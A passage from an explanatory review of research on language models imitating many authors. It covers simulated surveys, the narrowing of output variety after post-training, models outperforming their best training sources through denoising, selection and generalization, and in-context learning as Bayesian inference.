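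| Predictor that gives each drink a third | 3 of 3 | 1.58 bits | 0 | 0.23 |
| Predictor that always gives tea | 1 of 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 |

The first predictor matches the population perfectly but can't tell the two groups apart. The second has nearly five times the real resolution because it assumes that everyone in a group follows the group's tendency, as stereotypes do. So more entropy or resolution is an improvement only until it reaches the level found in the real population. All four measures are also indirect measures of a prior over authors, since one kind of author can give varied answers and two kinds can give the same answer.

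### Simulated surveys and experiments

In 2023, Argyle and colleagues reported promising early results from simulating people with language models. Later work, including a 2025 study by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, found that models portray the members of a group as more alike than they really are.

To get a more general answer, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets of multiple-choice answers from people in more than 130 countries. The datasets include opinion polls, personality tests, choices between gambles and moral dilemmas. One is OpinionQA, a set of American poll questions that Santurkar and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each of 45 models received a description of a group and predicted what share of it chose each answer. The score is

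100 × (1 − distance of the prediction / average distance of an even spread)

where the average is over all the questions in a dataset. A perfect prediction scores 100, and spreading the probability evenly over the answers scores 0 on average. If the café were a dataset with one question, the stereotyping predictor would score 57 and the one that always gives tea would score −136.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest score, 40.8. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. These models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well score higher, since larger models in the same family generally did better. More reasoning made little difference, and Claude's score fell slightly, to 39.5, when it could reason before answering.

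Models were best at predicting people's opinions and self-descriptions, and worse at predicting their choices in gambles and moral dilemmas. On Machiavellian attitudes, conspiracy beliefs and ratings of jokes, even the best models were often less accurate than assuming that answers were spread evenly across the options. Hu and colleagues suspect that safety training makes it harder for models to simulate unusual or disapproved views. That is a plausible explanation for the results on the first two topics, but taste in jokes may just be hard to predict.

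In another 6,343 tests, the description specified one trait of the group, such as its age or religion. The five best models all scored lower on these tests than they did for the general population on the same questions, by 1.3 to 4.6 points. The drop was 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious they were and 1.2 for groups defined by gender. Hu and colleagues chose these questions because groups answer them differently, so the drop on ordinary questions is probably smaller. We also can't tell from the scores whether the models made groups too similar or exaggerated their differences.

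The datasets had too few people of each kind to test combinations of traits, such as women aged 30 to 49. This is a serious gap in the evidence that models learn a broad prior over authors, because that claim depends on how finely a model distinguishes kinds of author. Two models could do equally well with women in general and with people aged 30 to 49, but differ greatly with women aged 30 to 49.

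Another way to get a better simulator is to train a model on human choices. Binz and colleagues (2025) made Centaur by fine-tuning Llama on a large collection of psychology experiments. Centaur scored 8.5 on SimBench, which differs from its training data. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored lower, but the instruction-tuned version scored 16.6, about twice as high as Centaur. Training on laboratory experiments apparently helped Centaur only a little with other kinds of question.

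Across eight models, the scores correlated strongly with results on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning (0.94), and less strongly with results in competition mathematics (0.48). The correlation with MMLU-Pro is only weak evidence that breadth over authors improves capability, because larger models also know more facts, which would raise both the scores and the MMLU-Pro results.

### Who is missing from the corpus

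More than two billion people do not use the internet, and thousands of languages have no established written form. Even people who write every day say far more than they write, and hardly any of that speech ends up in a corpus. The speech that is included is often edited, as in interviews, or invented, as in novels. Young children write almost nothing, so adults write most of the text in a child's voice.

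A model can still learn about such people from what others write. In the mixture formula, they have almost no share as authors but some as characters. A model trained on thousands of novels can write as a six-year-old, but it will reproduce the mistakes that novelists make about six-year-olds, and training on more text by novelists wouldn't correct the mistakes they all make.

The survey results suggest that models can predict the answers of groups who have written little well. The models did well on Afrobarometer, for example, which polls people across Africa. But pollsters publish their results, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the data may have been in the models' training text. They also used the English version of every question, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can write as a speaker of Wolof or Tigrinya.

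Surveys also miss some groups of people. Only eight of the 20 datasets come from representative samples, some come entirely from internet users, and polls of adults leave out children. When a group is missing from both the training corpus and a benchmark, the benchmark cannot measure how well models reproduce that group, so the published scores probably overstate how well models cover humanity as a whole.

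### How post-training narrows the range

Post-training with human ratings has a different goal from predicting text. In the usual version, developers raise the average rating r of the model's replies, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the earlier model p. The ideal result is

q(reply) ∝ p(reply) × exp(r(reply)/β)

If β is 0.1 and two replies start out equally likely, a rating 0.4 higher makes one reply e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as the other. Its probability rises from 50% to 98%. A slight preference among raters can therefore almost eliminate a good alternative.

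Hu and colleagues give a further reason why training on ratings reduces variety. Pre-training minimises KL(p || q), which is large when the model gives little probability to text that people write. Training on ratings minimises the divergence in the opposite direction, which lets a model concentrate on one good kind of reply and ignore others. This difference matters only if the model can't match its target exactly. If it can, the loss of variety comes entirely from the narrower target.

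An early experiment suggested that this narrowing affects the authors a model can imitate. Hamilton (2024), in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, collected 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models. The prompts combined three options for each of six features, including the writer's education, gender and ethnicity, the intended reader and the type of story. Each combination was phrased in two ways, giving 1,458 prompts per model. The oldest model had only been instruction-tuned, the next had also been trained on human ratings, and the newest, gpt-3.5-turbo, had been trained further for conversation.

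A program then grouped the stories by vocabulary. The gpt-3.5-turbo stories fell into more distinct, recurring groups, such as stories about a man called Kofi, a tree and a village. The names Amara, Rachel and Mary kept appearing regardless of which author the model was supposed to be writing as. Hamilton concluded that the model was close to losing the ability to write as different authors.

The repetition is striking, but the conclusion is too strong. The program grouped stories by their words, so it could miss differences in how a nurse and a farmer would each write about a tree. It found no coherent topic for most of the older models' stories, which could mean that they were more varied or just more rambling. The comparison also didn't include a base model.

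Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for repetition on a larger scale, testing more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests, with 50 replies to each. They converted the replies into vectors and scored similarity by comparing the vectors' directions, where 1 means the same direction. The average similarity between one model's replies to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' replies ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most wrote that time is a river, and a smaller group wrote that it is a weaver.

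In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) questioned how to interpret these numbers. Jiang and colleagues had used the similarity of replies to unrelated requests, about 0.1, as a baseline. But two replies to the same request share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. Using replies from the original study, Schaeffer and colleagues found that same-request pairs with different ideas typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-request pairs in one of the original tests. So the models do repeat themselves, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

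In a new set of 750 metaphors from 15 models, 80.5% of replies compared time to a river and 13.6% to a weaver. Metaphors for time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so people might choose it just as often. To check, they asked a small group of crowdworkers, but discarded the answers because they suspected that most came from language models.

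Comparisons with base models are better evidence that post-training is responsible. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on seven datasets, most of which record how people's answers vary. They calculated the probability each model gave to each valid answer, then measured how far these probabilities were from the real distribution. The instruction-tuned version was further away in 20 of 21 comparisons, the exception being Llama on a task about random draws from an urn.

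Hu and colleagues found a more mixed pattern across 13 pairs of models. Post-training improved scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agree, but the benefit shrank as disagreement grew, and base models did better on the most divisive questions. The scoring may explain some of this. Spreading probability evenly across the answers scores 0 on average but does well where people are evenly divided, and even the best base model scored only 15.9 overall. A base model that spread its probability almost evenly could therefore do better on divisive questions while having learned little about the people who answered them.

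The two studies also measured the models' answers differently. Sorensen and colleagues measured the probability that a model would give each answer. Hu and colleagues did this only for base models, and asked instruction-tuned models to state the percentages instead. They report that, for instruction-tuned models, the stated percentages were consistently more accurate than the answer probabilities. A post-trained model can therefore report that people disagree, yet give nearly always the same answer when asked the question directly.

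### Lost, or seldom sampled?

If a kind of author never appears in a model's output, the model may be unable to write as that kind of author, or may do so very rarely. A few dozen samples can't distinguish these possibilities. A kind of author with a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in each reply has about a 5% chance of appearing at least once in 50 replies, and about a 95% chance in 3,000.

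Changing the request is more efficient. In the metaphor experiment, 132 of the 750 replies gave a list of metaphors instead of one. Of the 37 things that models compared time to, 26 appeared only in these lists. The models that wrote the lists could evidently produce the rarer ideas, though they seldom gave one as a single answer. But most of the lists came from five of the 15 models, so the others may be able to produce fewer ideas.

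Schaeffer and colleagues also told each model it was a poet known for startling imagery. One measure of variety, the number of independent directions in which the vectors varied, rose from 44 to 120. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The prompt clearly changed the wording, but there is little evidence that it produced more ideas.

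Predictions about individuals show more directly what remains after post-training. In one test, Sorensen and colleagues gave models some of a person's answers to the World Values Survey and had them predict the next one. The base version of Gemma 3 12B was right 42.1% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 40.4%, but the average loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10. In this test, post-training only slightly reduced the model's ability to choose the right answer, but it did much more damage to the probabilities, making the model far too confident when it was wrong.

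The strongest evidence that models keep this range comes from retraining them. Sorensen and colleagues propose Spectrum Tuning, which trains a model on about 39,000 sequences. Each contains a description and several outputs from one source, such as one person's opinions or repeated draws from a random process. The researchers applied this method to base and instruction-tuned models, then tested the models on data from other sources. They also counted how many different valid answers each model gave in 100 attempts at tasks with many right answers. The table shows averages for the three model families.

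| Model | Distance from the real distribution | Different valid answers, description only | Different valid answers, description and three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.083 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.228 | 11.7 | 20.7 |
| Base, then Spectrum Tuning | 0.069 | 36.7 | 49.2 |
| Instruction-tuned, then Spectrum Tuning | 0.069 | 33.4 | 45.2 |

With this extra training, instruction-tuned models matched the real distributions as well as retrained base models did, and gave nearly as many different answers. The training seems more likely to have uncovered a range the models still had than to have taught it again, because 39,000 sequences are very few compared with a pre-training corpus and the test data came from other sources. But the tests would not show whether the models had permanently lost the ability to reproduce a few rare kinds of author.

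Base models also have abilities that some prompts don't bring out. With only a description, they gave 5.8 different valid answers, mainly because most of their output didn't fit the task. Adding three examples to the prompt raised this to 44.2, so a model's measured range depends partly on the prompt.

The effect of this narrowing on capability is a separate question, but in Spectrum Tuning the same instruction-tuned models did about as well as their base versions, or better, on most of the general tests.

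### Reading out a prior by iterated learning

Prompts usually contain evidence, so a model's answers reflect its posterior. Iterated learning can recover the prior from such answers. Psychologists developed the method to study people, and *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) applied it to GPT-4.

In one experiment, researchers told GPT-4 a man's age, such as 51, and asked how long he would live. If it answered 78, a program picked a random age between 1 and 78 and asked the same question about a man of that age. As these steps are repeated, the answers depend less and less on the starting age.

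To see why the chain settles on the prior, let h be the predicted lifespan and d the age in the question. If h already follows the prior p(h), then choosing d from p(d | h) gives each age its overall probability p(d). A model that draws its next answer h′ from its posterior gives it with probability

Σ p(d) × p(h′ | d) = p(h′)

where the sum runs over all ages. The new answer follows the prior as well, so the prior is stable. Chains that start elsewhere will approach it under fairly general conditions.

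Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 steps with GPT-4 for each of nine quantities, such as lifespans, the earnings of films and the bias of a coin. By their statistical test, the chains settled after one to 11 steps. The most common values were close to those from earlier experiments with people, though Zhu and Griffiths had to compare many of the distributions by eye. GPT-4's priors were often less variable than the human ones. Its priors for the reigns of pharaohs were more realistic than people's, because people tend to assume modern lifespans.

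The method assumes that a model answers by sampling from a posterior, and it is uncertain whether a post-trained model like GPT-4 does this. As a check, Zhu and Griffiths used the priors they had found for causal strength to predict GPT-4's answers to related questions. For causes that produce an effect, the predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the answers, compared with 0.85 for predictions that treated all strengths as equally likely. For causes that prevent an effect, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72. This is only modest evidence that the chains had found the right priors.

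None of these priors concerns authors, but one could adapt the procedure. A model would read a short passage, describe its probable author, write a new passage as that author, and then describe the new passage's author without seeing the earlier description. After many steps, the descriptions would approach the model's prior over authors if its reading and writing followed the same probabilities. This condition is demanding because the model would have to write the evidence itself, whereas a simple formula produced each new question about lifespans. When writing as a surgeon, for example, the model might produce a passage that it would not recognise as a surgeon's. The passages would also have to be short, because if each one revealed its author almost completely, the chain would stay with the same author for a very long time.

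### Models and individual people

The breadth claim compares a model with one person, but these experiments compare models with whole populations, groups of participants or each other. None measures how wide a range of people a single person can reproduce. A SimBench score of 40.8 is far from perfect, but it might be better than almost anyone could do. A person who assumed that everyone would answer as they do would score below zero on any question that divides people fairly evenly. An experienced pollster would do much better, at least for countries they had worked in.

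Researchers could give individual people the same group descriptions and questions as the models and score them with the same formula, separating results for familiar and unfamiliar groups, as in a fair test of author recognition. Open-ended writing would need a similar comparison, in which one person writes as 50 different people under supervision to prevent them from using a language model.

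## When can an imitator of many people outperform each of them?

A model that could imitate each contributor to its corpus, but only one at a time, would do no task better than the best contributor at that task. To do better, it has to combine what different contributors wrote. Researchers can describe this way of gaining capability from many authors more exactly than any other, because they can simulate the authors, decide what each one knows and compare the model with all of them.

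### Beating the best source

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, gave the effect its name and its definition. Let r(x, y) be the reward for giving answer y to question x, for example 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If a source f gives answer y with probability f(y|x), its average reward is

R(f) = E[Σ f(y|x) r(x, y)]

where the sum runs over the possible answers and E is the average over the test questions. A model f̂ that has learned to imitate several sources transcends them if

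R(f̂) > maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

The model must therefore score higher than the best source on the test as a whole, as in the strong grade that Cunningham defines. It may still score lower than people outside its training data.

An exact imitator can't outperform its best source if all k sources answer every question equally often. It gives each answer with the sources' average probability, (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x), so its reward is the average of theirs, which can't be higher than the best one. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model can outperform every source. In denoising, the model favours the most common answer instead of giving each answer as often as the sources do. In selection, the sources write more about what they know. In generalization, the model combines facts from several sources to answer questions that none of them could answer.

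### How a vote removes mistakes

Suppose three judges are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right in 0.6³ = 21.6% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2%, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With eleven judges, it is right about 75% of the time.

In the last column of the table, the judges find the same questions hard. They are still right 60% of the time overall, but they are right 70% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 20% of the time on the rest.

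| Judges | Majority right, independent mistakes | Majority right, same questions hard for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 65% |
| 11 | 75% | 74% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% |

On the hard questions, adding judges makes a wrong majority more likely, so even a very large group is right only 80% of the time overall. *Odds Law* (2026) proves the general rule that, as the group grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the share of questions on which each judge is more likely to be wrong than right.

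A language model can get a similar benefit from sampling at a low temperature, which favours likely tokens. At temperature τ, the usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a chess model gives a strong move a probability of 40% and four different blunders 15% each. It plays the strong move 40% of the time at temperature 1, 64% at 0.5 and 97% at 0.2. Since the model's probabilities reflect how often players chose each move, at temperatures near zero it almost always plays the one they chose most often.

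The comparison with voting isn't exact, because each player can divide a vote among several moves. Suppose two players each find the strong move 40% of the time. The other 60% of the time, one plays a move that loses a queen and the other plays a different move that loses a rook. If they voted for the moves they play most often, each blunder would get one vote and the strong move none. But averaging their probabilities gives the strong move 40% and each blunder 30%, so the model chooses the strong move even though both players usually blunder.

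Voting can settle on the right answer without a majority, as long as that answer has more support than any single wrong one. If a wrong answer is even slightly more common than the right one, voting settles on the wrong answer instead. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives a short proof of this for repeated samples from a model.

### Learning chess from weak players

Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess games from the Lichess database for January to October 2023, which contained about a billion games. They trained networks with 50 million weights to predict the next character in the record of a game. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and others had limits of 1300 and 1500. The training data included moves and results but no ratings, rules or pictures of the board. They then estimated each network's rating from 300 games against three levels of the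 chess engine Stockfish.

At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500, though one passage gives a figure closer to 1450 for the first. At higher temperatures they lost this advantage over the players. For the network trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning after a move by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. One would expect this if weak players mostly play reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders that differ from player to player.

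The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that random mistakes alone don't explain the difference between a 1500 player and a 2000 player. Moves also varied less in the games with higher rating limits, at least in positions common enough to measure. But this doesn't show which explanation is right, because moves would vary less whether better players made fewer mistakes or shared more of them. None of the three networks got much beyond 1500, which might also be the limit for a network of this size without the board as input.

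Zhang and colleagues prove that denoising at a low temperature also lets a model outperform a single source that usually gives the best answer but sometimes answers at random. Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Said What*, had already shown a similar effect with images of handwritten digits. When they changed half the training labels to other digits at random, the network's error rate on new images rose only from 1.01% to 2.29%. With 80% of the labels wrong, it was 8.23%. Even then, the right digit was still the most common label on images of a given digit, at 20%, compared with about 9% for each wrong digit.

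Abreu and colleagues found the same effect with facts. They built an artificial encyclopedia of about 25,000 invented people, places and things, connected by 54,500 facts. In one experiment, each of 100 simulated experts knew a random 20% of the facts and believed a false version of each of the rest. On a typical fact, about 20 experts agreed on the truth, while the other 80 believed various false versions. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on paragraphs the experts wrote about their beliefs. The model answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always chose the most likely token, but at temperature 1 it did only about as well as a single expert.

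### Mistakes that people share

Real people's errors are not independent, and even slight agreement on a wrong answer can make it more common than the right one. Suppose one person in a hundred knows the answer to a question with 20 options and the other 99 guess at random. The right answer gets about 6% of the votes and each wrong one about 5%, so a model that chooses the most common answer is right. If two of the 99 always give the same wrong answer instead of guessing, that answer gets nearly 7% and the model chooses it.

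Shared errors can limit how well a vote among language models works. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Combining models worked better in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), where researchers used agreement between different models to choose among twelve answers from one model. This method scored higher than choosing that model's most frequent answer on all seven benchmarks, and the largest gap was 56.7% to 36.7%. The researchers attribute the gain to differences between the models' errors.

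These models may have learned the same errors from similar corpora, so the results don't show how much human authors' errors overlap. They do show that voting may not help even when the voters' average skill is high.

### People who write about what they know

Selection can work even when people share errors. Suppose half the questions on a home-repair website are about pipes and half are about wiring. A plumber is right 90% of the time about pipes and 30% of the time about wiring. These rates are reversed for an electrician, so each is right 60% of the time overall.

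| Who writes the answers | Accuracy of a model that imitates them in proportion |
|---|---|
| Each writes half the answers on both subjects | 60% |
| Each writes 80% of the answers on their own trade | 78% |
| Each writes 80% of the answers on the other's trade | 42% |

Abreu and colleagues state a condition for the improvement in the second row. For two sources a and b, let g(a|x) be the probability that a wrote the answer to question x, and let rₓ(a) be a's average reward on that question. Then the model can transcend both only if

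E[(rₓ(a) − rₓ(b)) × (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

For the model to score higher than both sources, the source that does better on a question must, on average over the questions, also write more about it. This follows because the model scores higher than a only if E[g(b|x)(rₓ(b) − rₓ(a))] is positive, and higher than b only if E[g(a|x)(rₓ(a) − rₓ(b))] is positive. Adding the two expressions gives the condition. In the table, the left side of the condition is 0, then 0.36, then −0.36.

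Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee transcendence. Suppose the plumber were right 90% of the time on both subjects, the electrician were right 30% of the time on both, and the plumber wrote 80% of all the answers. The left side would again be 0.36, but the model would score 78%, less than the plumber. The theorem also assumes that the model samples answers in proportion to their probability. At a low temperature it doesn't, and transcendence is possible even if everyone writes equally often about everything.

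To test selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts in their artificial encyclopedia into 5,000 areas and gave each expert different areas of knowledge. If an expert knew a share s of an area, it included a fact from that area with probability

αs + (1 − α)

With α = 1, experts never wrote about areas they knew nothing about. With α = 0.8, they mentioned facts from those areas a fifth as often as facts from areas they knew completely. Accuracy rose with α and became almost perfect with enough experts, even when each knew only 1% or 10% of the encyclopedia.

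Abreu and colleagues present selection as a remedy for shared misconceptions, but they seem to have drawn each expert's errors separately. Those errors would still partly cancel, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of selection from that of denoising. A stronger test would give all the non-experts the same false beliefs.

The last row of the home-repair table also has real counterparts. Cunningham expects imitators to do badly on conspiracy theories, partisan politics and pseudoscience, because the people who write most about them are often the least accurate. When he asked GPT-4 in 2023 for the characteristics of Virgos, it listed them as though astrology were factual. But this may be a reasonable interpretation of his question, since someone who asks about Virgos usually wants to know what astrologers believe.

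### Facts that nobody has put together

One person knows that a guided tour costs €50 and that leaving out lunch saves €10. Another knows the same price and that leaving out the boat trip saves €15. Neither can work out the price without lunch and the boat trip, but someone who reads what both have written can work out that it is €25, if the discounts add up. Cunningham's mathematical model has this structure. He suggested translation between two languages when nobody speaks both as a real example, though he knew of no confirmed case.

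In Abreu and colleagues' version, each expert knew only one area and made no mistakes. One expert might know who wrote a film and another which award that writer won. The test was to name the award won by the film's writer without being told who the writer was. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B on the experts' paragraphs and on 80,000 two-step facts, each within a single expert's area, so that the model could learn how two-step questions work.

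| Method | Accuracy on two-step questions that cross areas |
|---|---|
| Baseline using simple statistics about the facts | 20% |
| Standard training | 34% |
| Varied phrasing of the single facts | 37% |
| Model writes down the intermediate name first | over 60% |

The models answered nearly all single-fact questions correctly, so the difficulty lay in combining facts. Rephrasing the two-step examples made no difference, but adding more of them helped steadily. Abreu and colleagues argue that a learner biased toward simple solutions should learn to combine facts once two-step examples outnumber single facts by a fixed margin, which covers the extra storage that combining requires. Beyond that point, memorising the examples would take more storage than combining facts. With 80,000 two-step examples and 54,500 single facts, accuracy was still only 34%, so either the margin is large or the network's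 bias toward simple solutions is weak.

Abreu and colleagues point out that writing down the intermediate name turns the task into selection, because each step then requires a fact that some expert knows. A model may therefore need to write out its reasoning to get most of the benefit of training on text by different specialists.

### Cunningham's five mechanisms

Two years earlier, Cunningham had proposed five ways in which an imitator could surpass people. Three match the modes described by Abreu and colleagues.

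| Cunningham's mechanism | How the imitator gains | Mode in Abreu and colleagues | Fewest people needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | It averages away inconsistent answers | Denoising | 1 |
| Specialization | It answers each question like those who write about the subject | Selection | 2 |
| Interpolation | It combines what different people know | Generalization | 2 |
| Better priors | It finds a pattern that people missed in their own observations | None | 1 |
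| Tacit knowledge | It uses judgments that people can make but not explain | None | 1 |

The "priors" in the table are assumptions about how the world works, not about authors. Cunningham imagines a model trained on astronomical records that detects a cycle no astronomer has noticed. If someone asks the model where Venus will be on a certain date, it may repeat the astronomers' mistake, but if it is given the start of a record of Venus's observed positions, it may continue the record correctly. He had no clear case of a language model doing this.

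Cunningham's evidence for tacit knowledge comes from models trained on human ratings. People preferred one such model's summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, but he notes that the human writers may have had different aims from the raters. Ratings also add information about quality that plain imitation lacks.

Abreu and colleagues say their three modes don't cover the discovery of new skills. Zhang and colleagues similarly warn that denoising provides no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts. A model could therefore show transcendence in these experiments and still be limited in its capacity for original work.

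### Does the model need to know who is writing?

Denoising does not require a representation of authors, and detailed knowledge of them can interfere with it. If a chess model has identified a weak player from the opening, a low temperature only makes it repeat that player's usual blunders more reliably. Averaging across players cancels these blunders only if the model is uncertain which player it is imitating or does not distinguish between players.

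Some chess models reproduce human mistakes by design. According to *Playing Dumb* (2026), Maia-2 receives both players' rating categories with each position and has learned to match human play at that level, including the mistakes.

A network can do selection without representing authors, although selection looks more promising for the idea of a prior over authors because g(a|x) is a posterior over authors given the question. For example, a network can learn that questions about pipes usually have certain answers without representing plumbers, because the counts of answers to each question already reflect who wrote them. In Abreu and colleagues' test, each prompt asked about a single fact and gave no other evidence about an author, so a model that had only learned these counts would do equally well. Generalization requires even less information about authors, since facts fit together in the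 same way whoever supplied them.

Other experiments suggest that a model of authors can help when it has the right information. Guan and colleagues trained a network to grade eye disease from images that 54 doctors had labelled. When they trained it on the doctors' average opinion, it misgraded 23.83% of test images. When they instead trained it to predict 30 of the doctors separately and the rest as a single group, then averaged the predictions, the error rate fell to 21.86%. Weighting some doctors more than others reduced it to 20.58%, but letting the weights depend on the image brought no further gain.

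*Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that imitated three simulated players, each skilled at one of three small games. The program estimated how good each player was in each situation and learned most from the better ones. When the players were almost useless outside their own game, the program scored 0.70 on average, against 0.44 for the best player. When the players chose the right action at least half the time outside their own game, the program no longer beat the best player.

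In both studies, the program knew which person had produced each example. A language model usually has to infer this, and doing so would help most where non-experts write most of the text. In the last row of the home-repair table, electricians write only 20% of the answers about wiring, and the model is right 42% of the time. Suppose the prompt contains a technical phrase that electricians use 16 times as often as plumbers. The probability that an electrician is writing then rises from 20% to 80%, and the model's accuracy rises to 78%. A model that used only the subject would stay at 42%. Karvonen's skill vector likewise produced its largest gains where the network had apparently inferred weak players.

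Researchers could use Abreu and colleagues' artificial encyclopedia to test whether a model of authors matters. They could train one language model on the original paragraphs and another on paragraphs made by exchanging sentences between different experts' paragraphs about the same entity. Every fact and error would appear equally often in both sets, but no mixed paragraph would have a single author. Before each test question, they could give both models several sentences by a reliable expert. If the first model did better, its advantage would have to come from learning that the sentences in a paragraph shared an author.

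## Is learning from a prompt a matter of inferring its source?

Given the text "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was", a large language model will usually continue with "Polish". It does this without being told to give nationalities and without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning, and it is the most obvious link between a broad prior and general capability. If a model has a prior over very many sources of text, it may need only a few examples to infer what kind of source would produce the prompt, and it can then continue as that source would. The same process could work for translation, classification, arithmetic and tasks that nobody planned for in training.

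### Examples as evidence about a hidden concept

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, suppose that every document has a hidden concept that governs how it continues. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, credits them as the first to explain in-context learning as Bayesian inference. In their illustration, the concept is the usual layout of a Wikipedia biography, which moves from a name to a nationality to an occupation. Training rewards a model for inferring the concept, just as it does for inferring the author. A prompt then sets off the same inference:

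p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

This is the mixture formula with concepts in place of authors. As the examples accumulate, p(concept | prompt) concentrates on the concept they share.

A prompt is an unnatural document. After giving Einstein's nationality, a biography would go on to his occupation, whereas a prompt may move on to Gandhi, so every join between two examples is misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues prove that the model still infers the right concept if, for every rival concept, the evidence from one example outweighs the distortion from one join. They measure this evidence as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the right concept's predictions and the rival's, summed over the example's tokens.

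Suppose an example favours the right concept by 3 bits on average and a join can mislead by at most 1 bit. Ten examples shift the odds by at least 20 bits, a factor of about a million. If the examples were half as long and provided 1.5 bits each, ten would shift the odds by at least 5 bits, a factor of 32. Longer examples therefore help even when the answers in them are no more informative.

The proof assumes that the model matches its training distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept occurred in training. To test real networks, Xie and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial documents, about 10 million tokens, from five concepts. Each concept was a hidden Markov model, a set of probabilities for moving between unseen states that each produce tokens. The table shows results for a vocabulary of 50 tokens and prompts containing 64 examples of ten tokens each. The LSTM is a type of recurrent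 network.

| Network | Loss on new documents | Accuracy on prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 85% |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 96% |

Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts. The LSTM learned best from prompts even though its loss was slightly higher than the larger transformers' loss, so loss on ordinary documents doesn't fully determine how well a network handles unusual ones.

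When Xie and colleagues trained a transformer on only one concept, extra examples in the prompt no longer helped. They also didn't help after training on random sequences, even though these contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. The network evidently needed to be trained on several concepts, each of which held throughout a document. It also failed on prompts from five new concepts, which suggests that it had learned to recognise only the concepts in its training data.

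A concept in this sense need not be an author. Thousands of people write biographies with the same layout, and one of them may also write recipes and letters.

### Variety in the training data

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers on images of handwritten characters instead of text. Each sequence contained eight characters, each followed by a number as its label, and then a ninth character whose label the network had to predict. In the basic version, each of about 1,600 characters kept the same label throughout training, so a network could succeed by memorising the labels. The test used two characters that the network had never seen, labelled 0 and 1 at random, with four examples of each, so the network could learn the labels only from those examples.

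The networks learned to use the examples only if the training data contained many different characters and these came in bursts, so that the ninth character in a sequence had often appeared among the first eight. Going from 100 characters to 1,600 improved in-context learning, and adding rotated and mirrored versions, for 12,800 in all, improved it further. Giving a character several possible labels, but using only one of them within each sequence, also helped.

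In most of these experiments, networks that learned well from examples were poor at remembering labels. Networks did both well when a few characters were very common and most were rare, roughly as words are in natural languages.

Text has these properties partly because authors tend to repeat their rare words and to keep to any unusual meaning they give a word. But no writer produced the bursts in this experiment. The data set did contain drawings of each character by 20 people, and using all 20 tended to strengthen in-context learning compared with repeating a single drawing. Adding random noise to a single drawing also tended to strengthen it, which suggests that the benefit came from variation in the images rather than from having different people draw them.

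The networks also did nearly as well on new characters as on those from training, whereas Xie and colleagues' transformer failed on new concepts. The two experiments also had different results for recurrent networks, which never did better than chance on the characters.

### Solving tasks outside the training set

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied one family of tasks and found a threshold for how many a network has to see in training before it can solve new ones. Each task was a hidden list of eight weights, w. A prompt contained up to 16 examples of an input x and an output y, where y was w · x plus noise, and the network had to predict each output from its input and the earlier examples. The researchers drew all the tasks from the same bell-shaped distribution but trained each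 network on a limited number of them.

They compared the networks with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor has a prior over the training tasks only, and estimates w as their average, weighted by the posterior:

ŵ = Σ wᵢ exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²) / Σ exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²)

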